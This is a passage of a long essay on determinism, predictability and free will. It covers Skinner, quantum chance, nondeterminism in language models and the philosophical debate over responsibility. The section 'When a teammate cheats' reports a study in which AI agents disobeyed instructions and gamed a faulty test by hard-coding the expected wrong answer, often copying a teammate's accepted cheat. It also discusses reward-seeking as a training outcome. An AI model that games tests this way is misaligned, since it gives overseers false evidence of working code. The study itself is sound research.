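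If the collapse theories are right, determinism is false, but behaviour might still be almost completely determined, as the path of a billiard ball is for a few collisions. Quantum chance would affect a rat's next lever press only if something amplified it. The physicist Arthur Compton imagined a "massive switch amplifier" that would enlarge tiny quantum fluctuations until they could affect the brain. A Geiger counter wired to a lamp amplifies quantum events in a similar way, so amplification is possible. Experiments are needed to find out whether nervous systems do it, and how often.

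Lloyd (2013), in *A Turing test for free will*, cites a calculation by Max Tegmark from 2000 as showing that contact with the surroundings suppresses any role for extended quantum states in the brain. That is a problem for theories in which the brain works like a quantum computer, but it does not rule out that one quantum event could change when a single channel opens and a chaotic process could then enlarge the difference. If the difference began at a billionth of a billionth of full size and doubled at each step, it would need only about 60 steps to reach it. But nervous systems also average out disturbances and correct errors, so the doubling might not continue uninterrupted. To show that it does, researchers would have to trace an effect from a quantum event to a movement.

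Quantum chance can also affect behaviour from outside the animal. An experimenter could use a Geiger counter to select which of a pigeon's pecks produce food. On the usual reading of quantum mechanics, nothing would have determined the bird's reinforcement history in advance. But that history, together with the bird's genes and surroundings, might still determine each peck. Skinner's claim about what controls behaviour could therefore be true of the pigeon even if determinism is false.

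### Trying to foresee one's own decision

An observer may also fail to predict a deterministic system because the calculation takes too long. Lloyd applies this to deciders, meaning anything that takes in a problem, processes it and answers yes or no. He assumes a computer could in principle simulate the process, which is true of any system governed by the known laws of physics.

Suppose a program could predict any decider's answer to any problem within the number of steps the decider is allowed. We could then build a decider that, when given its own description as the problem, runs the program on itself and gives the opposite answer. The program would be wrong about this decider, so no such program can exist. Any method that correctly predicts all deciders must sometimes take more steps than the decider takes.

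The result is stronger when there is no time limit, because no program can work out for every decider whether that decider will ever reach a decision. Alan Turing proved the original version in the 1930s, for whether computer programs eventually stop.

Keeping the forecast secret, which would work with Skinner's contrary car buyer, does not help here, because the decider makes the forecast itself.

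Lloyd's argument does not depend on chance, because it works equally well for deterministic, random and quantum deciders. *Constructive realization of self-referential prediction limits in quantum control* (2026) presents a design for a quantum device that runs a prediction program on a description of itself. The device's final reading is deterministic, so the prediction fails because of self-reference, not quantum randomness.

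Lloyd concludes that a decider cannot in general know its decision by any process shorter than making it. The proof shows only that every method must fail or run slowly in some cases, and those cases may be unusual. Many decisions can be predicted more quickly. Lloyd used to study the menu at a restaurant in Santa Fe for a long time, feeling that anything was possible, but he always ordered the same half plate of chile rellenos, as his wife knew he would.

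The argument is also about the number of computational steps, not the time they take, so an outside observer with a much faster computer might finish first. Even a late prediction could be useful evidence. Krumm and Müller imagine a computer that scans a cook's flat at night, locks itself in a safe and works out what he will make for breakfast. If it kept getting the answer right, that would be equally good evidence that his state the night before had determined what he made, whether the computer finished before he ate or a week later.

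### What a measured noise level means

Two people who watch the same doubling map can correctly report different amounts of noise. Someone who sees only L and R can predict each new letter no better than chance, while someone who measures x to 20 digits before every step can always predict it. A noise level therefore depends on what the observer knows about the system, and it means little until the researchers say what the observer knew. The learning noise in the replay experiments, for instance, was measured relative to the record of rewards and choices, and an observer who could also see people's pupils would have found less of it.

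If a new measurement improves the forecasts, some of the earlier noise was related to something the old record left out. If it makes no difference, another measurement still might. Data can therefore show that some of the noise was not chance, but they cannot show that the rest is chance. A trainer who knows only a pigeon's genes, history and surroundings will predict its next peck equally badly whether the remaining variation comes from a quantum event, a chaotic process or an unmeasured draught in the box.

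## Artificial systems whose history can be recorded and rerun

The operators of a computer program can save its complete state, copy it and start both copies from exactly the same point, which nobody can do with a pigeon. Language models, the programs behind chatbots, are an especially useful test case for Skinner's thesis because rewards shape them too, and engineers can in principle record every reward.

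A language model is a large neural network that writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Its weights are billions of adjustable numbers that determine how probable each possible next token is, given the text so far. Developers usually train a model in two stages. In the first stage, they adjust the weights so that the model predicts text that people have written. This stage is not reinforcement, because the model does nothing that has consequences. In the second stage, the model writes answers, a person or a program scores them, and the scores serve as rewards.

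### How a reward changes a model

The basic rule for the second stage is older than language models. Williams (1992), in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*, described it for networks that choose their outputs partly at random. In current notation, the policy-gradient update is

Δθ = α(r − b)∇log π(a|s).

Here θ stands for the weights and Δθ for the change in them. The policy π gives the probability of action a in situation s. For a language model, the action is the next token and the situation is the text so far. The gradient ∇log π(a|s) is the direction in which a small change to the weights would raise the log probability of the action fastest. The reward is r, the baseline b is usually an estimate of the expected reward, and α sets the step size. The update makes an action more probable if it earns more than the baseline and less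 probable if it earns less.

Take a model with a single weight w that chooses between answers A and B, and picks A with a probability of p = 1/(1 + e^(−w)). Its gradient is 1 − p after choosing A and −p after choosing B. With w at 0, each answer has a probability of 50%. Suppose the model picks A and earns 1 point, the baseline is 0.5 and α is 0.8. Then w rises by 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.2, and the probability of A goes up to 55%. (Manna's simulated flies learned by the same rule, with a shock counting as −1 point and no baseline.)

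The baseline makes learning depend less on luck. Suppose that A always earns 1 point and B always earns 0.8. Without a baseline, w rises by 0.4 if the model picks A first but falls by 0.32 if it picks B, so the worse answer becomes more probable just because the model tried it. With a baseline of 0.9, w rises by 0.04 whichever answer the model picks. The average change is 0.04 with or without the baseline. Williams proved more generally that, with any baseline that does not depend on the action just chosen, the update on average moves the weights in a direction that raises the expected reward.

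A real training run, though, is made up of single updates that depend on which actions the model tried. Williams assumed that the learner explores through randomness in its own output. Training cannot reward an answer that the model never tries, just as food cannot reinforce a lever press that the rat has not made. Two training runs with different random draws will therefore reward different actions, and their reinforcement histories can diverge.

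Language models often get one reward for a whole answer. Williams's rule for this case adds up the gradients from every step and multiplies the total by the same r − b. If a model makes an irrelevant remark and then solves an arithmetic problem correctly, the update makes the remark more probable along with the working. The remark will also appear in wrong answers, so the effect tends to cancel out over many updates.

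None of this requires the model to want reward. In the formula, r only affects the size and direction of a weight change, and the network need not receive it as an input. The 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target* describes a person who presses a button whenever an AI system puts rubbish in a bin. Each press strengthens whatever led to that action, such as recognising rubbish and reaching for it. The system could later learn what the button does and still have no tendency to press it, because its training never strengthened pressing.

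According to the essay, selecting for systems that earn a lot of reward need not produce systems that aim at reward. Training selects equally strongly for aiming at anything that always accompanies reward. For example, if reward comes only from reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, a system that aims at red objects will earn as much as one that aims at reward.

This reply shows that reward-seeking does not follow from the formula, but it does not show that reward-seeking is unlikely. If training sometimes rewards something other than the intended task, for instance because a test is faulty, a system that aims at reward will receive more of it than one that aims at the task. The essay also leaves open how the argument applies to a model already trained on a vast amount of human text, and such a model may have learned a good deal about how developers score it. To find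 out what a particular system pursues, researchers have to offer it either the task or the reward alone.

### Fixed weights and a changing context

An animal keeps learning throughout its life, so each rewarded lever press changes it slightly. A language model's weights usually stay fixed after release, but its context changes. The context is the text the model receives before writing the next token, which may include instructions, the conversation so far, stored notes and search results.

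A released model's past affects it in two ways. Training shaped the weights, which are the same at the start of every conversation. Later events in a conversation affect the model only through the context, and deleting the context removes their effect. Researchers can therefore replay the same rewards to a new copy of the model that the first run has not affected. This avoids the main problem with replaying rewards to people, whose second run always comes after their first.

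### Differences that begin in training

Developers start training from random weights and present the training texts in a random order. A pseudo-random generator normally supplies both, so researchers can change its seed, keep everything else the same and measure the effect. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) notes that few have done this when fine-tuning large models (training an existing model further), because each repeat is expensive.

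In *Physics of Language Models* (2025), models with 1.3 billion weights varied greatly in their accuracy on standard tests across eight random seeds. Accuracy still varied substantially when every model received the same texts in the same order and only the initial weights differed. The models' ability to predict ordinary text was relatively stable, so models that predict text about equally well can still differ in what they can do.

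*Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) reports a fine-tuning run that was repeated with only the random seed changed. The test had 1,000 questions, so the choice of questions alone made each score uncertain by about 3.4 percentage points. The variation between training runs was roughly twice as large. The models always picked the most probable token, so random choices during the test could not explain this. The paper acknowledges that it had been reporting differences between training methods that were too small for its setup to measure.

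*Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) compared the next-token probabilities of models trained with different seeds. During training, the models' predictions quickly became more alike, then sharply diverged, then slowly became more alike again, although this second convergence did not occur in the smaller models. Predictions converged sooner and more reliably for common words than for rare ones, perhaps because the training text contained many more examples of the common words. *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?* (2026) summarises other seed studies, which found that repeated training runs were broadly similar, with a few outliers, and that a finished model can retain traces of its seed.

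Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025), in *The Butterfly Effect*, investigated how small a change is enough to make identical networks turn out differently. They removed all randomness from the training of networks that classify pictures. At a chosen moment they copied a network, slightly changed the weights of one copy, and trained both copies on the same pictures in the same order. When they did this at the start of training, changing a single weight was enough to produce two clearly different networks. One sign of the difference was that networks with weights in between those of the two copies performed worse than the copies.

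Small changes made as early as 0.5% of the way through training had much less effect, and after the halfway point only very large ones still mattered. The differences between the copies did not grow exponentially, so despite the paper's title, this is not chaos in the strict sense. The experiment is better controlled than anything biologists can do with clonal fish, because the experimenters made the initial difference themselves and knew there was no other.

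Using the same seed does not guarantee the same model either. Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, found that models from two runs with the same seed agreed only slightly more on which requests to refuse than models with different seeds (correlations of 0.844 and 0.814). A seed fixes the random numbers, but small rounding errors can still differ from run to run. To determine how a model behaves, a record of its training would therefore have to include the initial weights and the details of the arithmetic, as well as every text and reward in order.

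### From scores to tokens

Once a model is in use, more variation can come from the choice of tokens. The network gives every possible next token a score, and softmax, the formula from the bandit models, turns the scores into probabilities. Engineers usually divide each score by a temperature T instead of multiplying it by β, so T = 1/β.

Suppose there are only two possible tokens, with scores of 2.0 and 1.8. At temperature T, the probability of the first is 1/(1 + e^(−0.2/T)), which is 0.55 when T is 1 and 0.88 when T is 0.1. At temperature 0 the formula would require dividing by zero, so programs always take the token with the highest score, which here is the first. Rounding errors are normally too small to overcome a gap of 0.2, but they could reverse the order of nearly tied scores, such as 2.0000 and 1.9999.

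To sample a token, the program draws a pseudo-random number between 0 and 1 and picks the first token if the number is below that token's probability. A draw of 0.60 selects the second token at a temperature of 1 but the first at a temperature of 0.1.

Sampling is a form of choice noise because it leaves the weights unchanged. But the chosen token becomes part of the context, so it can affect every later token. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, explain how this effect can grow in what engineers call an AI agent, a program that runs a model in a loop. The model's text can trigger an action, such as a database search, and the result goes into the context for the next round. Given the same complaint, a customer-service agent might look up the order on one run and pass the case to a human on another. The two runs then have different information to work with.

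Hydari and Iqbal describe the model's output, Y, in two ways. If S is the information available to the system, P(·|S) is the resulting set of token probabilities, and D is the procedure for choosing tokens, then the output is a random draw:

Y ~ D(P(·|S)).

If we also specify the state R of the pseudo-random generator, along with the weights and the exact arithmetic, the output is a fixed function:

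Y = D(P(·|S), R).

If all these conditions match for two copies of a model, both calculate the same probabilities and draw the same pseudo-random number, so they pick the same token. Their contexts then still match, and their generators have advanced by the same amount, so they also pick the same next token, and so on to the end of the text.

Both descriptions are correct. Someone who has only the texts may be unable to tell whether a random or a deterministic process produced them, as we would expect from Werndl's results. An engineer can find the random number generator by inspecting the program. This establishes whether the program is deterministic, but not whether its inputs, such as a seed taken from a Geiger counter, were produced deterministically.

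### Different answers at temperature 0

Even at temperature 0, where the program makes no random draw, the same question often gets different answers, because computers round numbers and the order of addition affects the result. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits. Adding 4 to 1,000 gives 1,004, which it rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 8, and 1,008 rounds to 1,010. Real chips keep more digits, but a language model does so many additions for each token that rounding can still change the answer.

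The order of addition changes mainly because a server processes several users' requests together in a batch, and its software may add the numbers up differently depending on the size of the batch, which depends on how busy the server is. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published in 2025, shows that the main cause is not the common explanation, which is that a chip divides the work among many processors that may finish in a different order each time. On one such chip, multiplying the same two large tables of numbers 1,000 times gave exactly the same result every time.

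The lab asked Qwen3-235B to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0. It got 80 different texts, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All the answers began with the same 102 tokens, but then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and the other 8 as "New York City". The remaining differences appeared later in the text. The lab then changed the software so that the order of addition no longer depended on the batch, and all 1,000 answers were identical. In a separate speed test, the change increased the time for a job from 26 seconds to 42.

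Fixing one more cause eliminated all the variation in the server's answers, which no animal experiment described so far achieved. The noise had therefore come from a hidden cause and not from irreducible chance. Thinking Machines Lab points out that the server was already deterministic, in the sense that the same set of requests would always have produced the same set of answers. It was unpredictable only to individual users, who could not see other users' requests.

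*Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) reports that answers also change with the number and type of chips. The problem is worse for models that write out long chains of reasoning, because a small rounding difference early on can change the argument and sometimes whether the answer is right. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) describes a method that makes one major part of the calculation give identical results on three types of chip.

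Even if an AI agent's arithmetic is repeated exactly, its context will differ if it reads a web page that somebody has edited since the first run. Using the same random seed does not prevent this.

### When a teammate cheats

A change in the surroundings can also affect behaviour much more predictably than rounding does. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave AI agents programming problems with a faulty test that accepted only a wrong answer, so every correct program failed it. Vaid instructed the agents not to tamper with the tests or write code to get round them, and to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. An honest agent could submit a correct program that failed, or report the fault. A cheating agent could write a program that recognised the faulty test and returned the wrong answer it required. Getting a good score by exploiting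 a flaw in how the work is marked, as this agent does, is called reward hacking.

Most of the experiments used gpt-5.6-luna, an OpenAI model whose weights stayed the same throughout. When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared record of their teammates' programs, each labelled as accepted or rejected by the system. When the record included a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% of agents cheated, compared with 4% when it contained only honest work.

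The difference between 7% and 94% overstates the effect of the cheat itself. The team instructions also stated that the system accepted any program that passed the visible tests, and this sentence also had a large effect. Agents working alone cheated in 30 of 68 cases when Vaid included it, while agents in teams with an empty record cheated in 4 of 68 cases when Vaid left it out. The teammates had also produced the record themselves, so accepted cheats may have appeared more often on problems where cheating was easy. In a later experiment, Vaid wrote the records in advance and varied the number of accepted cheats. One cheat still raised the rate from 44% to 96%.

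Vaid also tested whether the cheat would spread without approval. When the record included a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance, the rate of copying fell from 96% to 68%. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected nearly every cheat, but 59 of the 172 agents that then had a cheat in their record cheated anyway. Acceptance therefore affects copying, but it is probably not the only influence. A teammate's cheat also shows the agent a way to pass a test that honest work always fails.

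In Skinner's terms, most of this is an effect of the setting rather than the agent's reinforcement history, since the agent had not yet cheated or gained from cheating. Vaid also tested something closer to a history by presenting the accepted cheat as the agent's own earlier attempt, and 72 of 84 agents repeated it. All 84 copied it when the record attributed it to a teammate.

The effect mostly disappeared when agents no longer had the earlier conversation in context. Vaid gave agents a second problem with an empty record in the same conversation, and 70% of those that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on it, compared with 32% of those that had not. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, it cheated 39% of the time if the first agent had seen an accepted cheat and 32% if it had not.

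Training made a difference too. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and when its record showed that a teammate's cheat had been accepted, it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. Predicting what such an agent will do therefore requires knowing which model it runs on as well as its surroundings.

### What complete records make possible

If engineers record the weights, the context, the state of the random number generator, every tool result and the details of the computation, they can repeat a run exactly and then change one thing. If an agent cheats, for example, they can return to the moment before it started writing, change the label on its teammate's program from accepted to rejected, keep the same random draws, and check whether it cheats again. This tests whether the label caused the cheating in that particular case. Experimenters with animals have to compare groups or different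 occasions, because they cannot repeat the same peck by the same pigeon with and without food.

Hydari and Iqbal recommend recording each step of an agent's run, because the final answer often doesn't show where two runs diverged. Repeating a run with a new seed can show how much the sampling mattered, and repeating it with an old copy of a web page can show how much the page mattered. Engineers could in principle study a model's training in the same way, by retraining it without one of the rewards. That is practical for small networks like those of Kwok and colleagues but extremely expensive for the largest models.

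Replaying a run is much easier than predicting one. Engineers replaying a run already know everything that influenced it, but beforehand they do not know what the user will type next, what a web page will contain or how busy the server will be. Even if they could fix all of these, the most reliable way to predict the run would be to run a copy first, which takes about as much computing as the run itself. Lloyd's argument about deciders rules out a faster method that works in every case, although there may be shortcuts in many particular cases.

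Engineers can inspect every weight in a model, but they usually cannot work out from those billions of numbers what it will write. Hydari and Iqbal calculate that a model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens has about 10^94 possible ways to continue a text by 20 tokens. If two tokens are nearly tied at any step, a small difference can determine which continuation the model produces.

A rough description can be more useful. Someone who knew only that the record contained a teammate's accepted cheat, and nothing about the weights, the seed or the server, could have predicted that a gpt-5.6-luna agent would cheat and been right about 94% of the time. Predicting the program it would write would have been much harder. In Vaid's first experiment, every agent that cheated wrote its own code, even though some agents had a working cheat to copy.

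## Whether a caused choice can be the agent's own

Skinner expected science to get rid of autonomous man, the inner person who starts actions without prior cause, and many people fear that it would get rid of responsibility too. Suppose a man steals a bicycle, and his genes, his surroundings and the consequences of his past behaviour determined that he would. He did not choose his genes or the home he grew up in, so it seems to follow that the theft was not up to him.

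The man may have helped produce his own history, as the flies in the maze did by turning one way or the other. Perhaps he chose the friends who taught him to steal. But if history fixes every act, it also fixed his choice of friends, and the same argument applies to each earlier choice, back to a time before he had chosen anything.

The neuroscientist Robert Sapolsky makes a biological version of this argument in *Determined* (2023). He explains an act by working backwards from the neurons that fired a second earlier, through that morning's hormones, recent months, adolescence, childhood, the womb and genes, to the culture that shaped the person's ancestors. Each earlier stage helped to produce the later ones, and the person did not control where the chain began. Sapolsky asks readers to picture a graduation ceremony and a man collecting rubbish at the back. He argues that if the man and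 a graduate had swapped genes, family and schooling, each would now be in the other's place. He would accept free will if someone showed him a neuron whose activity did not depend on its past.

Sapolsky's evidence shows that many things nobody chooses influence behaviour, but not that they determine it. The philosopher Christian List (2011) points out in *Free will, determinism, and the possibility of doing otherwise* that studies of genes, upbringing and social background usually account for only part of the variation between people. Sapolsky answers that no single science rules out free will, but that all of them together do. Nobody has shown this. The cloned fish still differed from one another when experimenters had fixed nearly everything on Sapolsky's list, although the remaining differences may have had causes too.

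Sapolsky's test also requires a neuron to fire independently of its past. Such firing would be unaffected by everything the person had learned and valued, so it would hardly make an act more theirs. According to Philosophy Break's *Compatibilism*, the philosopher John Martin Fischer complained in a harsh review of Sapolsky's book that popular discussions often leave free will undefined.

### The consequence argument

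In *An Essay on Free Will* (1983), Peter van Inwagen gave an argument that needs no list of biological causes. It starts from determinism in the strict sense, and its conclusion is that if determinism is true, nobody can ever do anything except what they actually do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arguments for Incompatibilism* (2003) sets it out with a symbol, N. "Np" means that p is true and that nobody has, or ever had, any choice about it. Van Inwagen used two rules:

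- Alpha: if p is logically necessary, then Np.
- Beta: if Np, and N(if p then q), then Nq. Suppose that the sun will explode next year. If nobody has a choice about that, or about the fact that an explosion would end all life on Earth, then nobody has a choice about whether life ends next year.

Let H be the complete state of the world long before there were people, L the laws of nature, and A the fact that the man steals the bicycle. The argument then runs:

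1. Necessarily, if H and L, then A. (This is what determinism means.)
2. Necessarily, if H, then (if L then A). (This restates step 1.)
3. N(if H, then (if L then A)). (From step 2, by Alpha.)
4. N(H). (Nobody has a choice about the distant past.)
5. N(if L then A). (From steps 3 and 4, by Beta.)
6. N(L). (Nobody has a choice about the laws of nature.)
7. N(A). (From steps 5 and 6, by Beta.)

Choices have effects even if determinism is true. The man's decision caused the theft, and he would not have taken the bicycle without it. But if the argument works, he could not have decided otherwise.

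Van Inwagen later accepted that Beta is invalid, because of an example by Thomas McKay and David Johnson. Nobody tossed a fair coin, though somebody could have. Nobody had a choice about the fact that it did not land heads, since nobody can make a fair coin land heads, and the same is true of tails. With Alpha, Beta then implies that nobody had a choice about the fact that it landed neither way. This is false, because somebody could have tossed the coin, and it would then have landed one way or the other.

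He repaired the argument by giving N a stricter meaning. N now applies to p only if nobody could have done anything that might have made p false. Someone could have tossed the coin, and it might have landed heads, so "it did not land heads" no longer qualifies and the example fails. The distant past and the laws of nature still seem to qualify.

David Lewis replied in 1981 by examining what an ability to do otherwise would involve. Suppose that determinism is true and that Lewis keeps his hand down during a vote. If he had raised it, either the past or the laws would have been different. In Lewis's view, the past would have been the same until shortly before his decision, when an event forbidden by the actual laws would have occurred. Raising his hand would not have caused that event. He therefore claims only that he could have done something that would have required slightly different laws,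 which is a much weaker claim than that he could have broken a law, for instance by throwing a stone faster than light.

Cyr and Gilley (2025), in *No Easy Compatibilism*, argue that such replies have a drawback, because the actual past and the actual laws seem to limit what anyone can do now. Other compatibilists hold the laws fixed and let the past vary instead, which has a similar drawback. The disagreement is about what we should hold fixed when we say that somebody can do something. Lewis shows that having an ordinary ability does not imply having a magical one. But if we hold fixed everything up to the moment of choice, determinism leaves only one possible act.

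### Why chance does not seem to help

Even if determinism rules out free choice, chance may not restore it. Van Inwagen took this worry seriously and named it the *Mind* argument, after a philosophy journal that had published versions of it. In a passage reprinted in Peped's *Van Inwagen's Libertarianism* (2012), he describes it as the argument that an act that happens by chance is not under the agent's control, and so is not free.

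He later illustrated the worry by imagining a replay. Alice is deciding whether to lie or tell the truth, nothing determines which she will do, and she tells the truth. God then returns the world to its state a minute earlier, a thousand times. If Alice tells the truth in about half the replays and lies in the others, her character and reasons cannot explain the difference, because they were the same at the start of every replay, so what she does seems to be luck. Engineers can do something similar with a language model by restoring its state and changing only the random seed.

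Together, the two objections seem to leave an agent no role in her own choices. Suppose that Alice's history gives her a 70% chance of telling the truth. She did not choose the causes of that figure, and chance settles the rest. Changing how much is determined, by making the figure 100% or 50%, would not answer the complaint, so any account of free choice has to reject part of it.

Robert Kane, a libertarian (in this debate, someone who believes that we have free will and that determinism is false), tries to show that an undetermined choice can still be under control. He describes a businesswoman who sees an assault on her way to an important meeting. She wants both to stop and help and to get to the meeting, and the conflict creates noise in her brain that leaves the outcome open. Whichever she does, she succeeds in something she was trying to do, for a reason she had. Chance does not always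 cancel responsibility. If a man tries to smash a glass table and succeeds, he is to blame even if it was a matter of chance whether the glass would break.

Kane's comparison supports holding the woman responsible for either choice, but it does not explain why she helped instead of going to the meeting. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that her reasons have causes of their own, so she is still not the ultimate source of her actions. Other libertarians, such as Roderick Chisholm, say that the agent causes the choice directly and that nothing causes the agent to do so. This makes the agent the source by definition, but it is hard to see what it explains about the replay. Alice would cause the choice to tell the truth in some replays and the choice to lie in others, and nothing about her would explain the difference.

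### Acting for reasons

Compatibilists reject the idea that an agent must be the ultimate source of a choice. Bourget and Chalmers (2020) surveyed 1,785 English-speaking philosophers for *The 2020 PhilPapers Survey*. Of those who answered the question on free will, 59.2% accepted or leaned towards compatibilism, 18.8% libertarianism and 11.2% the view that there is no free will (PhilPapers, *Free will*, 2020). Compatibilism covers more than one position. Lewis thought that people could do otherwise even if determinism is true. Semicompatibilists, as Cyr explains in *Is Semicompatibilism Unstable?*, hold only that people in a deterministic world could be free enough to be morally responsible even if they could never have acted differently.

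Harry Frankfurt prepared the way for semicompatibilism in 1969. In his example, Black wants Jones to do a certain thing and can control Jones's brain if Jones shows any sign of deciding against it. Jones decides to do it for his own reasons, so Black never interferes. Jones seems fully responsible, yet it seems he could not have done anything else. Critics reply that Black has the power to take away Jones's alternatives but never uses it, so Jones still has them. Even if they are right, the example suggests that we judge Jones by how he actually came to act.

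In 1971 Frankfurt proposed that an act is a person's own when it comes from a desire the person wants to act on. In this sense, an addict who gives in to a craving they hate does not act freely, but someone who acts from sympathy and wants to be moved by it does. Daniel Dennett emphasised practical abilities, such as foreseeing harm and reconsidering a plan. Evolution and learning could produce these abilities whether or not the world is deterministic.

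Fischer and Mark Ravizza give a more exact test in *Responsibility and Control* (1998). They say that a person controls an act when it comes from a process, such as ordinary deliberation, that is the person's own and responds to reasons. To check this responsiveness, we imagine the same process facing different reasons. The person must recognise reasons in an intelligible pattern, so someone who sees a £100 fine as a reason not to steal should see a £1,000 fine as one too. In at least one of the imagined cases, the process must also lead the person to act on a good reason to do otherwise. Determinism does not prevent anyone from passing, because the test is about what would happen in other circumstances.

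On this account, some of Skinner's evidence counts in favour of control. A rat that stops pressing the lever when the food stops is adjusting to consequences. But Fischer and Ravizza also require an agent to recognise some moral reasons, and they care about how the adjustment happens. A pigeon may peck thousands of times after its food has stopped, while a person can stop as soon as they are told that the machine is broken. The Brelands' pigs kept rooting at their coins even when this left them short of food, so they are more like the addict than Jones.

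### The manipulation objection

Acting for reasons may not be enough to make a choice the agent's own, because somebody else could have supplied the reasons. Derk Pereboom gives four versions of a story in which a man called Plum kills someone for selfish motives. In the first, neuroscientists control Plum's reasoning from moment to moment. In the second, they programmed him at the start of his life. In the third, his family and community trained him so rigorously as a child that he reasons selfishly. In the fourth, he grew up normally in a deterministic world. In every version, Plum endorses his desire and would have held back if he had seen strong enough reasons to. Most people think Plum is not responsible when neuroscientists control his reasoning. Pereboom argues that no difference between one version and the next is large enough to affect responsibility, so Plum is not responsible in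 the fourth version either.

The story about training resembles deliberate conditioning. In *Walden Two*, Skinner's planners arrange rewards so that the residents want to do what the community needs. The residents do what they want and feel free, but Kane objects that this freedom is shallow because they had no say in what they would want.

Fischer and Ravizza can exclude some cases because they require the process behind an act to be the person's own. People make the process their own by learning to see themselves as agents whose choices have effects and as fair targets for praise and blame. A process that neuroscientists installed last night would fail this test. But a careful trainer could teach a child to see themselves this way, as ordinary parents do. Michael McKenna suggests running the argument in the other direction. If we start with the ordinary Plum and think it is an open question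 whether he is responsible, then it is also an open question whether the trained Plum is responsible.

Some of the objection's force may come from the presence of another person with a plan. A trainer who keeps watching can correct Plum whenever he deviates, which does not happen in an ordinary upbringing. Pereboom replies that we would judge Plum the same way if a machine that had formed by accident had produced his reasoning. That is a fair reply, but if the trainer's intentions are irrelevant, the question becomes whether Plum can still respond to reasons. By this standard, training is compatible with control unless it removes the person's ability to notice new reasons and change. Compatibilists who take this line have to accept the uncomfortable conclusion that some products of deliberate conditioning act freely, though parents also routinely condition their children.

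Adding chance would not remove the discomfort. If the neuroscientists could make Plum only 95% likely to kill, the remaining 5% would not make the killing any more his own.

The reasons also have to lead to the act in a suitable way. Cyr and Gilley discuss an example by Alfred Mele in which Martians use rays to move a man called Norm exactly as he intends. Norm cannot tell that anything is wrong, yet it is doubtful whether he is acting at all. This is a problem for Scott Sehon, who holds that an act is free if its goal makes sense of it, whatever caused it.

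### Letting chance supply the options

Two-stage accounts, which go back to William James in the 1880s, offer another answer to the luck objection by keeping chance away from the moment of choice. Chance helps to determine which possibilities come to mind, and the agent then selects among them for reasons. Dennett set out a version in 1978 as the best he could offer libertarians, though he did not think free will required it. Evolution has a similar division, in which mutations arise by chance and selection is not random. Song learning in young finches is also similar, because a finch varies its song and keeps the versions closest to an adult's.

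Suppose a woman has a job offer in another city, and there is a 30% chance that she will remember, before she decides, how much she would miss her sister. If she remembers, she will turn the job down, and otherwise she will accept it. In both cases she weighs the considerations properly, and the decision follows from what she cares about. The decision would be much less her own if a roulette wheel picked her answer after she had finished thinking.

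Luck still plays a part, however, because her values are the same either way and whether she moves to another city depends on a memory she did not choose to have. She can reduce the luck by thinking longer or asking a friend, but if chance no longer affected the result, the consequence argument would apply again. Dennett also recognised that a pseudo-random generator could suggest options just as well as irreducible chance. This account therefore explains how noise could be useful to someone who chooses for reasons, but not why the noise would have to be undetermined.

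### Mitchell's argument from noise

Kevin Mitchell, a geneticist and neuroscientist, also uses the two-stage idea in *Free Agents* (2023), but he gives noise a further role. He argues that the physical details of a brain and the laws of physics do not fully determine what happens next, because processes such as the opening of ion channels are partly random, and that the organisation of the whole organism can therefore help to determine it. Evolution and learning have connected neurons so that they respond to broad patterns of activity and ignore many details. A pattern that indicates a predator has the same effect whichever of many combinations of spikes makes it up. In Mitchell's view, the animal runs because of what the pattern means to it, so its own reasons produce the act.

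Mitchell's premise that the lower levels are open requires irreducible chance, and no recording has shown that neural noise is irreducible. Suppose it is, and that the laws of physics, applied to the complete state of an animal's brain, give a 70% chance that the animal will run. That state already includes how the neurons are connected, and so whatever physically makes up the animal's reasons. Those reasons therefore can't raise the chance to 90% unless the laws are wrong. If the chance stays at 70%, whether the animal runs is still partly a matter of chance, so the luck objection still applies.

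Mitchell can reply that without this organisation the figure might have been 10%. That is true, and it is a good reason to explain the running by the animal's reasons rather than by single molecules. But the same organisation could guide a deterministic brain. Mitchell needs the noise to escape the consequence argument and the organisation to escape the luck objection, but it is not clear that the two together give an animal more control than the organisation alone.

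In *A Mathematical Formalization of Self-Determining Agency*, Ohmura, Carr and Kuniyoshi (2026) argue, in a related objection to an earlier paper that Mitchell co-wrote, that close integration does not explain how a whole could have effects beyond those of its interacting parts. In their own model, the higher level has separate laws and steers the lower level by feedback. But if the parts still obey the laws of physics, those laws already fix what the parts will do, or how probable each outcome is.

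### List's alternatives at the level of agents

List agrees with van Inwagen that free will requires real alternatives, but denies that physical determinism removes them. Suppose a woman at a meeting could be in either of two brain states that count as the same psychological state, with the same beliefs, desires and surroundings. Under the laws of physics, she raises her hand if she is in one brain state and keeps it down if she is in the other. Her psychological history therefore has two possible continuations, even though each physical history has only one. List calls an act agentially possible if it occurs in at least one possible history that shares the agent's psychological past, so both acts are agentially possible for her.

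This is the same kind of coarse-graining that turned the doubling map into a string of Ls and Rs. An L can be followed by an L or an R, but nobody thinks the number has a choice, so List needs a further argument to get from branching histories to an ability. He argues that our best scientific theories of a subject are our best guide to what exists in it. In the best theories of human action, such as decision theory, people have several options, and their beliefs and preferences explain which one they choose. Adding an option can change the prediction even if nobody takes it. List thinks that if we accept that beliefs are real because we need them in these theories, we should accept that options are real too.

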